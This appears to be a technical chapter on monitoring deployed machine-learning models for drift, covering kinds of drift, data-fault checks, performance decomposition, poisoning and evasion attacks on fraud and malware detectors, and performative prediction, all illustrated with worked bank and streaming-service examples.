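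There is little evidence that acting on these estimates alone improves results. Nguyen and colleagues and Amoukou and colleagues measured detection but didn't test whether retraining or stopping a model after an alarm did more good than harm. Solozobov states that the fraud study doesn't validate the actions an alarm might trigger. Subasri and colleagues updated a model after label-free alarms, but the gain they report is implausibly large.

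The absence of an alarm should not reassure an overseer either, because these methods miss some harmful shifts and can't detect real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Solozobov therefore recommends checking true outcomes at regular intervals. A bank could have investigators label a small random sample of purchases every week, whatever the monitors show.

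## What sudden, gradual and recurring drift each indicate

A monitor's stored readings show when a drift began, how fast it grew and whether it has happened before. An alarm alone doesn't identify the cause, but this history offers a clue because some causes fit it better than others.

The pattern an overseer sees depends partly on how they chart the data. As Žliobaitė notes, the speed of a change is relative to the length of data examined. A rise that takes six hours looks like a jump on a weekly chart, while a seven-day moving average turns an overnight jump into a week-long slope. Changes can also happen at several speeds at once. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (Sato, de Freitas and colleagues, 2021) describes a company whose procedures change a little every week and more substantially over four weeks. A monitor with one fixed window may detect only one of these changes,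 so the overseer should look at the data over several time spans before deciding what kind of drift it is.

### Sudden drift

Sudden drift is the easiest kind to detect. Suppose the hypothetical bank gets labels for 7,000 purchases a week and its model gets 5% of them wrong. By chance alone, the difference between one week's error rate and the next has a standard deviation of about 0.37 percentage points. A jump of 5.2 points in one week is more than ten times that size.

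Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts in Data Streams*, measured how much harder slow changes are to handle than abrupt ones. They used insect data from six temperature ranges and scored each system by kappa, on which guessing gets 0 and a perfect classifier gets 1. A standard adaptive system scored 0.93 when the temperature range changed abruptly and 0.76 when each change took 2,500 observations. A system told about every change fell from 0.95 to 0.90, so missed drift explains most of the loss but not all.

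A sudden drift can come from a fault, a policy change, an attack or an outside shock, because all of these can start at a particular hour. The probability of each cause depends on how often it has caused sudden drifts before. For example, the bank might have records of 100 past drifts, where faults caused 20 and changes in customers' behaviour caused 80. If 18 of the drifts caused by faults and 24 of those caused by customers were sudden, a new sudden drift has a 43% chance of coming from a fault (18 out of 42). That is about twice the 20% for drifts in general, but a change in customers' behaviour is still the more likely cause.

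The bank can learn more by comparing the start of the drift with its log of software releases. Suppose it releases software once a week and 80% of its sudden faults begin within a day of a release. About one in seven sudden customer changes would also begin within a day of a release, by coincidence. A sudden drift with that timing then has about an 81% chance of being a fault. If the bank released software every day, all drift would begin within a day of a release, so the timing would not help distinguish faults from customer changes.

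Before retraining after a jump, the overseer should check several other things:

- **Does the change last?** Sato and colleagues distinguish permanent changes from momentary ones that affect only a few cases. Retraining on data from a two-day strike would prepare the model for conditions that have already ended.
- **Is it confined to one source?** A jump at a single payment processor is more likely to be a fault than one across all of them.
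- **Did the labels change?** A new definition of fraud, for example, can raise the measured error by itself.
- **Did the model change?** If the jump followed a model update, restoring the previous version may be the better response.

Both sudden and gradual drift can be either benign or dangerous. Sato and colleagues point out that sudden drift can follow a new regulation as well as an emergency. They also imagine an online store that starts giving its "gold" customers free express delivery. The share of express orders would jump on a date the store had chosen, and a model that predicts delivery times might need only routine retraining.

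Gradual drift can also be dangerous. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes a measuring device that begins to malfunction, giving wrong results occasionally at first and then more and more often, until most are wrong. If a hospital retrained its model every week on such a device's readings, the model would gradually learn the fault. Attackers can also change their behaviour slowly on purpose.

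### How gradual drift escapes a monitor

Žliobaitė notes that at the start of a gradual drift, the few examples from the new state are easily mistaken for noise. Later, a monitor can still miss the drift if the reference it compares new data against moves along with the data.

Suppose the bank's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. That is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the weekly difference, so it is too small to notice from one week to the next. For the rise to equal two standard deviations, the bank would need about 380,000 labels a week. Yet after a year, the error rate would have risen from 5% to 10.2%.

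A sliding reference, such as the past four weeks, moves forward with the data. If it lies $w$ weeks behind the current data on average and the error rises by $r$ points a week, the monitor measures a gap of

$$g=r\,w$$

This gap stays the same however long the drift continues. A fixed reference stays at one date, so the gap keeps growing:

| Reference | Gap after 12 weeks | Gap after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
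| Previous week | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Average of the previous four weeks | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| Week of release | 1.2 points | 5.2 points |

With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, the bank's alarm is triggered by a gap of roughly 0.9 points from the four-week average, or 1.1 to 1.2 points from a single earlier week. The bank would therefore detect the drift after about 12 weeks using the fixed reference, but either sliding reference could trigger an alarm only by chance.

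A fixed reference keeps raising alarms about changes the overseer has already examined and accepted. A double reference, which combines a fixed reference with a sliding one, helps distinguish these alarms from alarms about new changes. If both comparisons raise an alarm, something has changed recently. If only the fixed one does, the change was slow or happened some time ago. If only the sliding one does, conditions may be returning to what they were at release, for example after engineers have repaired a fault.

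A fixed reference can also move unintentionally. If a monitor compares new purchases with the training data, and nightly retraining always uses the latest 90 days, the reference moves forward every night. The overseer should therefore store the release data separately and require a person's approval to replace them as the reference. Even then, the original is worth keeping, because ten accepted rises of half a point add up to five points.

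*Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) lists two measures that help describe a slow change. Magnitude is the distance between the distributions at two times, and path length is the sum of the distances between successive steps. If the error rate rises steadily by 0.1 points a week, its magnitude and path length are both 5.2 points after a year. If it instead rises at that rate for 26 weeks and falls back at the same rate for 26, its path length is still 5.2 points but its magnitude is zero. Path length is hard to use on real measurements because chance variation adds to every step. At the bank, noise alone would produce a path length of about 15 points a year.

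### Slow change and sudden failure

A slow change in the data can also cause a model to fail suddenly. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) studied how models age when nobody retrains them. The researchers used 32 datasets on hospital waiting times, flight delays, weather and share prices, chosen to have no abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted. They tested four kinds of model on each dataset, including a neural network and a random forest. They simulated 20,000 deployments at random dates, each time training the model on one year of data and measuring its error some time later.

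Performance deteriorated in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. The study sets no minimum rise in error for deterioration, so this figure doesn't show how many models became unusable. The patterns of deterioration are more informative. Some errors grew slowly, while others stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year before it began to fail, while a linear model remained accurate throughout. In other cases the median error stayed low but the worst errors grew, which a monitor of the median would miss.

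A fixed model's expected error can rise only if $P(X,Y)$ changes, so a lasting rise must involve some drift. Vela and colleagues conclude that drift alone can't explain ageing, but their results are better evidence that a small drift can greatly increase one model's error and barely affect another's. A random forest, for example, averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the highest one in that data. If the price climbs slowly past that level, the forest's error starts to grow even though nothing unusual happened that day. A sudden rise in error is therefore weaker evidence of a sudden cause than a sudden change in the inputs is.

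Ageing isn't inevitable either: the hospital model on which Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M hardly deteriorated on later records.

### How systems store and recognise earlier states

If an earlier state returns, a system can reuse what it learned before. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines drift as recurring when the distance between the distributions of two separate periods is zero. It calls the drift cyclical if the states return in a fixed order, as the seasons do. Someone who uses a phone app differently at home and at work also produces recurring drift, but on a less regular schedule. Measured distances are almost never exactly zero, so a system needs a rule for how small a distance counts as a return.

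Widmer and Kubat's FLORA3 is an early system of this kind. It learns simple rules, such as "small and red", from a window of recent examples, and it stores a set of rules once they have become stable. It suspects drift when its accuracy is low and falling or its rules become too complicated for the examples they cover. It then shortens the window and does the following:

1. It looks for stored rules that fit the latest example and picks the set that best matches the examples in the window.
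2. It refits that set to the window and deletes any rules that no current example supports.
3. It replaces the current rules with the refitted set if the latter is simpler.

Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA3 on three artificial concepts, switching between them every 40 examples. When a concept returned, FLORA3 usually recovered faster than a version without a memory.

Later systems often store a separate model for each state. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) does this for time-series forecasts, because a single forecaster that keeps updating often forgets earlier patterns. In the usual procedure, as Halstead and colleagues describe it, a drift alarm prompts the system to compare recent data with each stored state. The system then reuses the best match, or starts a new model if nothing fits. But a gradual drift may never set off the alarm, and then the system doesn't search its stored states.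 Halstead and colleagues' own system, SELeCT, continuously compares the latest data with every stored state and takes into account which states have tended to follow one another. On the insect data with slow changes, it scored 0.87, compared with 0.76 for the standard system.

In *Recall or Relearn?* (October 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much such a memory helps. They used a pretrained model for tables that adapts to new conditions when given different labelled examples, without retraining. When an old state returned, the model's accuracy over the next 500 cases was 17% to 51% with the latest 1,000 examples and at least 99% with examples stored from the earlier occurrence. But discarding all old examples after a drift alarm and starting again still gave 81% to 88%, because the model needed only about 200 new examples to relearn these states.

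Wu and colleagues compared their full system, MICE, with this fresh start on 72 artificial streams. MICE was more accurate on 70 of them, by 2.85 percentage points on average. The gain was 5.17 points when states lasted 500 cases but only 1.48 points when they lasted 2,000, because relearning takes up a smaller share of a longer state. On standard test streams with states that are quick to learn, an earlier version gained only 0.1 points. A simple window of the latest 3,000 examples beat that version on 21 of 29 real streams with less than half the computation. MICE still had the higher average because it did much better on a few streams with sharp drift.

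Stored examples must also come from a single state. In one test, the system saved examples in blocks of 500. When the researchers moved the changes 200 cases into the blocks, some blocks contained two states, and a gain of 3.09 points over a fresh start became a loss of 3.67. An overseer who saves data for later use should therefore leave out the period around each change.

MICE detects changes by comparing the error on at most 300 recent cases with the error on at most 500 earlier ones, a reference that slides forward as new cases arrive. It declares a change only if the error has risen by at least 13.6 points. This worked well on the artificial streams, where states switched abruptly, but slow drift could easily go undetected.

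### Seasonal references and false matches

A seasonal reference compares current data with the same season in an earlier year. December's purchase amounts had a population stability index of 0.151 against the bank's ordinary reference, high enough to warrant an investigation. Suppose the shares in the four price bands were 26%, 30%, 24% and 20% last December and are 25%, 30%, 25% and 20% now. The index against last December is only 0.0008, so the false alarm disappears. Comparing error rates with the same week last year can also reveal slow drift, because a rise of 0.1 points a week adds up to 5.2 points over a year.

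Matching by date doesn't work well for seasons that depend on the weather, such as the peak in ice-cream sales, so a shop should match those by temperature as well. Vela and colleagues found yearly cycles in the errors of some flight and hospital models whose original data had no visible seasonal pattern. An overseer should therefore keep seasonal records of a model's errors as well as its inputs.

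The greater danger is that a new state can go unnoticed because it resembles an old one. If thieves adopt a new method in December and spread their purchases across the same price bands as Christmas shoppers, the index stays at 0.0008. A system that recognises states by their inputs would bring back last December's fraud model, which was not trained on the new method.

Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information*, measured how badly recognising a state by its inputs alone can fail. Their system, FiCSUM, summarises each state as a list of numbers, such as the average of each input and the model's error rate. On two artificial streams where only the rule for the correct answer changed, a version that used only the inputs had kappa scores of 0.41 and 0.34. Versions that used labels scored 0.97 to 0.98 on the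 first stream and 0.79 to 0.94 on the second. On streams where the inputs also changed, the inputs were often the better guide, so the full system combines both. However, it assumes that labels arrive immediately. A bank that waits 30 days for labels could not confirm until January that it had chosen the right December model.

Labels don't rule out a false match either. MICE treats a new stretch of data as a known state if using the old examples lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. Fraud is so rare that a model could miss all of it and still stay within that limit, so the bank should base the match on the share of frauds caught.

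FLORA3 also made false matches. When the third concept first appeared, it did worse than the version without a memory because it sometimes brought back an old concept by mistake. *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (Widmer and Kubat, 1993) reports an earlier experiment in which FLORA3 did much worse on that concept in two of ten runs because it had stored rules that were too general.

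If last December's data contained a fault or fraud that nobody noticed, using it as a seasonal reference will make the same problem look normal this year. When a season seems to have returned, the bank should have investigators label a small random sample of purchases, plus extra ones that look risky. It should then compare the stored model with the current one on both sets before switching.

The table sets out how an overseer can use each pattern:

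| Pattern | What it suggests | What it cannot show | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A fault, policy change, attack or outside shock | Whether the change is harmful, or whether it will last | Compare the start with release and policy logs; see whether one source accounts for it |
| Gradual (old and new alternate) | Spreading habits, or a device that fails more and more often | Whether the new cases are genuine | Examine and label a sample of the new cases |
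| Incremental (many small steps) | Wear, slow growth or slowly changing behaviour | Whether the total change is small, if the reference slides | Compare with the release data and with the same week last year |
| Recurring | A season or another known condition | Whether correct answers are the same as last time | Test the stored and current models on fresh labels, counting rare harms separately |

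## Separating broken data from a changed world

An overseer needs to know the cause of a drift to choose a response, and the pattern of the drift can offer clues. Retraining may help if the population or the relation between inputs and outcomes has really changed, but it makes the problem worse if the data feed is broken, as with the bank's currency fault.

The music-streaming service with the failed join shows how large the difference can be. Normally 10% of listeners are inactive, and 40% of those cancel, compared with 5% of active listeners. One month, 55% of listeners have no recorded activity. If they have stopped listening, and inactive listeners are as likely to cancel as before, about 24% of all listeners will cancel. But if the join has failed and replaced half of the active listeners' records with zeros, 8.5% will cancel, as usual.

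With the failed join, only 11% of the listeners recorded as inactive will cancel. A model retrained on these records would learn that figure. After engineers repaired the join, the model would give truly inactive listeners an 11% risk of cancelling instead of 40%.

### Data checks and what they miss

Simple checks on incoming data can find many faults before any labels arrive. The table draws on checks from two papers. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) runs them before its drift detectors, and *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) has similar ones for industrial sensors.

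| Check | What the monitor computes | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Share of empty entries | A supplier stops sending ages | A failed join, if the pipeline has already filled the gaps with zeros |
| Frozen values | Length of runs of one value | A sensor stuck at its last reading | A feed that resends an old stretch of varied readings |
| Range | Values outside fixed limits | An age of 430 | A €40 purchase recorded as €4,000 |
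| Units and scale | Average and spread, compared with a baseline | A large payment processor reports cents instead of euros | The same fault at a very small processor |
| Jumps | Average difference between successive values | Readings in the wrong order | A sensor whose error grows slowly |

Some of these gaps are easy to close. A monitor can count missing values before the pipeline fills them in, and it can look for exact repeats of earlier stretches of data. It can also check each source separately. Suppose the average purchase is €50. If a processor that handles a tenth of purchases starts reporting amounts in cents, the overall average rises to €545. If the processor handles only one purchase in a thousand, the overall average rises to about €55, which could pass for ordinary variation. But that processor's own average is still a hundred times too high.

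The frozen-value check raises false alarms on columns that are often idle, such as one with long seasonal runs of zeros. Sadeghian and colleagues ran into this problem on real data, so they set each column's limit as a multiple of its longest constant run in clean data. They also update the baseline only with records that pass the checks, so that a fault can't gradually become part of it.

Some faults preserve a column's average and spread. If a sensor's readings climb from 1 to 100 and a bug shuffles them, the mean and variance stay the same, and so do the results of the population stability index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, because none of these depend on the order of the values. But the average size of the step between consecutive readings rises from 1 to about 34. Sadeghian and colleagues added the check on jumps because randomly resampling a column can leave its mean and variance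 almost unchanged.

They state that resampling always destroys the order of data over time, but some columns have no meaningful order. Successive card purchases mostly come from unrelated customers, so the amounts already vary in no meaningful order. If a bug attached each amount to the wrong customer, the data could still pass all five checks. Only a test that compares combinations of columns, such as maximum mean discrepancy, might detect the bug. Someone who corrupts data on purpose can also choose values that pass the checks.

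*Moving Fast With Broken Data* reports that most machine-learning pipelines already check their data's schema, such as which columns and types to expect, but still suffer many corruptions. It also reports that stricter existing methods raised too many false alarms when adapted for Meta.

### Faults that look exactly like real change

No check on a single series of readings can separate certain faults from real changes. Klymenko proves this with a simple model of a sensor:

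$$y_t=x_t+b_t+n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the reading, $x_t$ the true value, $b_t$ the instrument's bias and $n_t$ random noise. If a water tank's gauge reads 2 cm higher than before, either the water or the bias has risen by 2 cm. Both produce the same readings, whether the rise is sudden or slow, so more data from the gauge won't show which one changed.

Two kinds of outside information can help distinguish faulty data from a real change. One is a physical limit. If the pump can raise the water by at most 1 cm a second, a sudden jump of 5 cm must come from the gauge or the data feed. The other is a second instrument, such as a flow meter, that measures how fast the water is rising and isn't affected by the gauge's bias. Similarly, a bank could compare the purchase amounts a processor reports with the money it later transfers.

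Klymenko tested a set of detectors on 2,942 simulated events, which included real process changes, failing instruments and corrupted data. With one series of readings, the detectors caught 96% of the events and identified the right cause for 91% of those. However, they attributed only 2 of the 207 slow sensor drifts they caught to the instrument. When a second series measured the rate of change, they attributed 198 of 213 to the instrument.

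On recorded industrial signals with artificial events added, the system detected 81% of events and raised 3.6 false alarms an hour, up from 0.22. Part of the problem was that the system switched off its checks for stuck and resent values on two of the eight sensors, because their coarse readings often repeat. Klymenko also designed the benchmark, and an overseer should expect the system to do worse on faults that nobody thought to include.

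### Splitting a fall in performance

Once some labels arrive, an overseer can estimate how much of a rise in error comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. A method by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compares the relation only on kinds of case that are common both before and after the shift. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the old and new frequencies of a kind of case $x$, its weight in this shared mix is

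$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Suppose a bank has two groups of customers:

| Group | Old share | New share | Shared mix | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established customers | 80% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| New customers | 20% | 80% | 50% | 15% | 25% |

For both groups, $pq/(p+q)$ is $0.8\times0.2/1=0.16$, so each gets half of the shared mix. The model's overall error has risen from 7% to 21%. The method splits this rise of 14 points in three steps:

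1. It keeps the old error rates and moves from the old mix to the shared one. The error rises from 7% to 10%, so changed inputs account for 3 points.
2. It keeps the shared mix and switches to the new error rates. The error rises from 10% to 15%, so the changed relation accounts for 5 points.
3. It keeps the new error rates and moves to the new mix. The error rises from 15% to 21%, which adds 6 points for changed inputs.

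Changed inputs therefore account for 9 points and the changed relation for 5. But the split depends on the mix used to measure the relation. Singh and colleagues use a two-step version that measures it on the new mix, where new customers make up 80%. On the same figures, changed inputs then account for 6 points and the changed relation for 8. An overseer should therefore be wary of acting when one cause accounts for only slightly more points than the other.

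Real data contain too many kinds of cases to list in a table, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. They give the most weight to cases that the classifier can't confidently label as either.

They tested the method on census data, using shifts whose causes they knew. When they trained an employment model mostly on people aged 25 or under, the method attributed the drop in accuracy to the inputs, and giving more weight to the older people in the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained no older people, reweighting was impossible, but collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

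In a third test, a model trained in West Virginia without data on people's education was used in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the fall in accuracy to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. A missing input can therefore look like a changed relation, and fixing it may not require new labels.

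### Which kind of shift is more common

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this split to US census and traffic datasets in a benchmark called WhyShift. In 169 pairs of training and target data, a model's accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points from one to the other. The changed relation accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of these pairs. For example, a model trained to predict income in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, with 89% of the loss due to the changed relation. Adding English-speaking ability as an input cut the loss to 2.1 points.

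Most of these comparisons are between places, though, while a deployed model usually faces change over time in one place. Liu and colleagues describe only one time-based case in detail. In that case, a model of public health insurance coverage trained on 2010 data lost 6.4 points on 2017 data, and the changed relation accounted for only 13% of the loss. Their 87% is therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed model's relation changes.

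Newer evidence from fraud detection also points to changed inputs. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that the inputs in a fraud dataset moved steadily away from the earliest data over three periods and stayed different in the fourth. It found no significant fall in performance and no detectable change in the relation between the inputs and fraud. But fraud made up less than 5% of cases, so a test based on overall accuracy could easily miss a change in what fraud looks like.

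A data fault can cause either kind of shift. The streaming service's failed join changes the relation between *recorded* activity and cancellation, so the split would attribute at least part of the problem to a changed relation. In Singh and colleagues' hospital study, the inconsistent count of emergency visits showed up as a change in inputs. An overseer should therefore run the data checks before interpreting a split.

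### Reproducing the change on labelled data

Leest and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper is the source of the failed-join example, propose a way to measure the effects of population changes and pipeline faults when both happen at once and recent labels are missing. Their first experiment shows why methods that assume a single cause are risky. They estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts cancellations, in three ways. The first assumed that performance hadn't changed. Reweighting gave more weight to old labelled records that resemble current ones, as if only the population had changed. Optimal transport matched current records to old ones and copied their labels, as if only the recording had changed. The average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

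| What really changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both causes were present, both methods did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues' own method recreates current conditions on old data with known labels:

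1. The pipeline records how it produced each input, for example whether a join succeeded, how old a stored summary was and which software version ran.
2. The monitor compares these records with those from the old period to find faults. It then copies the faults onto the old data. If ages are missing from 60% of current records, it deletes ages at random from the old ones until 60% are missing, and fills the gaps as the live pipeline does.
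3. It reweights the old records so that their mix matches the current one, using only inputs that the faults haven't affected.
4. It runs the model on the altered records and scores the predictions against the known labels. This gives an estimate of current performance.

To estimate the gain from one repair, the monitor runs the test again without that fault and subtracts:

$$\text{gain}=V(\text{current population, one fault repaired})-V(\text{current population, all faults})$$

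where $V$ is the model's performance. The other faults stay in place in both runs because they can affect what the repair is worth.

The researchers tested the method on twelve public datasets from the TableShift benchmark and on three datasets ordered by time: music subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. They added six kinds of fault: missing fields, failed joins, outdated summaries, delayed events, changed mappings between codes and values, and partial software updates. With missing fields and failed joins, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

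| Data | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport | Both causes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Music subscriptions | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Loans | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The method was usually the most accurate, but for the loan model's F1 score under the same faults, assuming no change gave a smaller error. Estimates of repair gain were more reliable. Matching the current population reduced their average error for every dataset, type of fault and performance measure.

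A simulated twelve-week case shows how the method could guide repairs. The case uses music-subscription data with five added faults and labels that arrive after 37 days. In week 6, the most valuable repair was to a table of payment types. Repairing the join with the user-profile table would have helped little, even though it had failed for many listeners. In week 9, the most valuable repair was correcting amounts in the wrong currency unit. The method identified this, while a version that ignored the change in population estimated that the repair would make the model slightly worse. In week 12, refreshing the outdated activity data would have lowered the F1 score because the model would have caught fewer cancellations.

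The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Reweighting assumes that listeners who match on the unaffected inputs are otherwise the same as before, and the monitor can't check this without new labels.

In the main experiments, the researchers also assumed that the monitor had correctly identified every fault. When four faults occurred together and the monitor had identified only some of them, the estimates became less accurate but remained useful. The researchers didn't test cases where the monitor identified the wrong fault, which could easily happen in a real system.

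### How practitioners tell the causes apart

Identifying the fault is often harder than detecting the shift. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who monitor models at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Data faults were the dominant kind of failure in six of the groups. Participants in five groups found shifts easy to detect but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless change. One said of their metrics, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down."

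Some teams asked business analysts about alarms, since the analysts knew about sales campaigns or supply problems that the monitoring system didn't record. This helps with events an analyst has noticed, but someone has to investigate each alarm by hand. One team described models that retrained on a temporary event and performed worse once it ended. Another took several months to discover that a faulty filter had excluded a quarter of its data.

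Technical records could have shortened some investigations. Only two groups had diagrams showing how data moved from source to model, and a participant in a group without one described spending about two weeks tracing a fault to a changed setting. That group recorded the versions of its settings but did not automatically compare them with the alarms.

The study is small, and four of the seven groups described monitoring that was still at an early stage. The researchers didn't check participants' accounts against dashboards or incident reports. Their findings show that these problems occur in several industries, but not how common they are.

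One team reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as a rise in missing values and a shift in the model's predictions. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to wake an engineer at night, but less safe for deciding whether to retrain, because a fault that hasn't yet changed the predictions can still corrupt the next version of the model.

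## Drift caused by adversaries or by the system itself

Accurate records can still be a bad basis for retraining. Someone may have produced them to mislead the model, or the model's own decisions may have changed the outcomes the records describe. Checks for accidental data faults usually miss both problems. Chat models that learn from users' ratings are also affected by both.

### Evasion and poisoning

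Attackers can evade the current model by changing their behaviour, and they can poison the next one by shaping its training data. The bank's fraudsters did both, whether or not they meant to, when they split their thefts into small purchases that many cardholders overlooked.

Attackers can test whether their malware evades detection before they release it. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, reports that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. The usual defence is to have experts regularly label new samples and retrain the detector on them, which works but is slow and expensive. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes detectors that decline to classify a program when their confidence is low. This helps with unfamiliar malware, but not with malware that the detector confidently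 classifies as harmless.

Fraud detection has the same gap. Solozobov notes that evasion can escape monitors that use only inputs, while poisoning makes label-based monitors unreliable when labels arrive late. Solozobov also simulated long delays in card-fraud labels and scored how well the available evidence supported decisions. After 60 days, the score was 0.418 without drift and 0.242 when the relation between inputs and fraud had changed.

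Retraining on correct labels can repair the damage from evasion, at least until the attackers adapt again, but in a poisoning attack the retraining itself causes the damage.

### Why slow poisoning looks like gradual drift

In gradual drift, a growing share $\alpha_t$ of the examples comes from a new distribution:

$$P_t(X,Y)=(1-\alpha_t)\,P_{\text{old}}(X,Y)+\alpha_t\,P_{\text{new}}(X,Y)$$

$P_{\text{new}}$ can describe customers' new habits or false records that an attacker is slowly adding. In the second case, $\alpha_t$ is the attacker's share of the data. The formula is the same in both cases, so a detector that receives only inputs and labels can't distinguish a well-made attack from a plausible new habit. Each retraining fits the false records better, so the error measured on the bank's own labels can fall while the bank's losses grow.

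In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) tried to build a detector that follows natural drift and ignores poisoning. They distinguish two attacks. The first corrupts scattered examples, which mainly disrupts adaptation to a real change. The second injects groups of examples that form a consistent false pattern, which can also trigger a drift alarm and make the system replace a good model.

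Their detector is a small neural network that learns to reproduce recent examples and raises an alarm when the trend in its reconstruction error changes. Two additions protect it from poisoning by limiting the influence of extreme examples on training and switching off inputs that look corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared the new detector with five established ones on six artificial and six real data streams of one million to 9.6 million examples. They simulated one attack by changing the labels of 5% to 25% of examples at random, and the other by inserting 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. The new detector came first on all twelve streams under both attacks. Its average score was 0.82 with changed labels and 0.75 with false patterns, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best of the others. It also came first when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels.

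The scores are hard to interpret. The study defines them as a relative loss of accuracy, so lower should be better, but it ranks the highest score as best. With five attack levels, the printed formula can't give more than 0.2, yet the reported scores reach 0.95. The order of the detectors is therefore more credible than the size of the gaps between their scores.

The study also reports that false patterns eventually pushed every established detector's results below random guessing. This is surprising because 100 patterns make up at most 2.5% of a stream. If they were evenly spaced, at least 9,000 clean examples would follow each one, which should give a model time to recover.

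A larger limitation is that the attacks had no goal. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish random noise from data that an attacker designs to cause damage, but their attacks changed labels at random, which is closer to noise. They also suggest that natural drift becomes steadily more common while attacks tend to be periodic and small. An attacker could make an attack look like natural drift by adding slightly more false records every week.

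### Evidence that points to poisoning

An overseer can look for evidence outside the inputs and labels. Suppose that over six months, small late-night purchases labeled "genuine" rise from 1% to 4% of the bank's 7,000 weekly labels, an increase of 210 a week.

The bank can first count the cards behind the increase. If customers' habits have changed, the 210 purchases should come from nearly as many cards. If a dozen cards account for most of the purchases, someone should find out who holds those cards before the model trains on the data. However, a new business client could legitimately make many purchases on a few cards, and thieves with thousands of stolen cards could spread their purchases across them.

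The bank can also ask who would gain if the model learned to accept such purchases. If most of the money goes to three recently opened shops, poisoning becomes more likely. This is weak evidence by itself, because honest shops also gain when a model blocks fewer of their customers. The check can also miss a competitor who only wants to damage the model, since they might receive no money.

A trusted sample gives more direct evidence. Investigators take a random sample of the purchases behind the increase and check for themselves whether each was genuine. Suppose that 0.1% of such labels are normally wrong and that poisoning raises this to 1%. In a sample of 300, investigators have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label if the data are poisoned and a 26% chance if they are not. If the bank raises an alarm only when it finds at least two wrong labels, it catches 80% of poisonings and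 raises a false alarm in just under 4% of cases without poisoning.

Even then, the alarm will often be wrong if poisoning is rare. If one in 20 such drifts is an attack, only a little over half of these alarms will be true. That is enough to justify holding the next update for a person to examine, but not closing customers' accounts. The sample can also miss an attack, because an attacker who is the cardholder will confirm every purchase when investigators call. In that case, they need other evidence, such as whether the shop delivered anything.

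Korycki and Krawczyk's detector uses none of this evidence, and they do not report how often it mistakes natural drift for an attack. A bank would have to estimate such error rates from its own past cases.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Drift can also come from the model's own decisions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

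Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using that model. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

where $Z=(X,Y)$. Each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if it is also the best one for the data that it produces itself, so that retraining would not change it.

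Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks towards zero if this factor is below 1.

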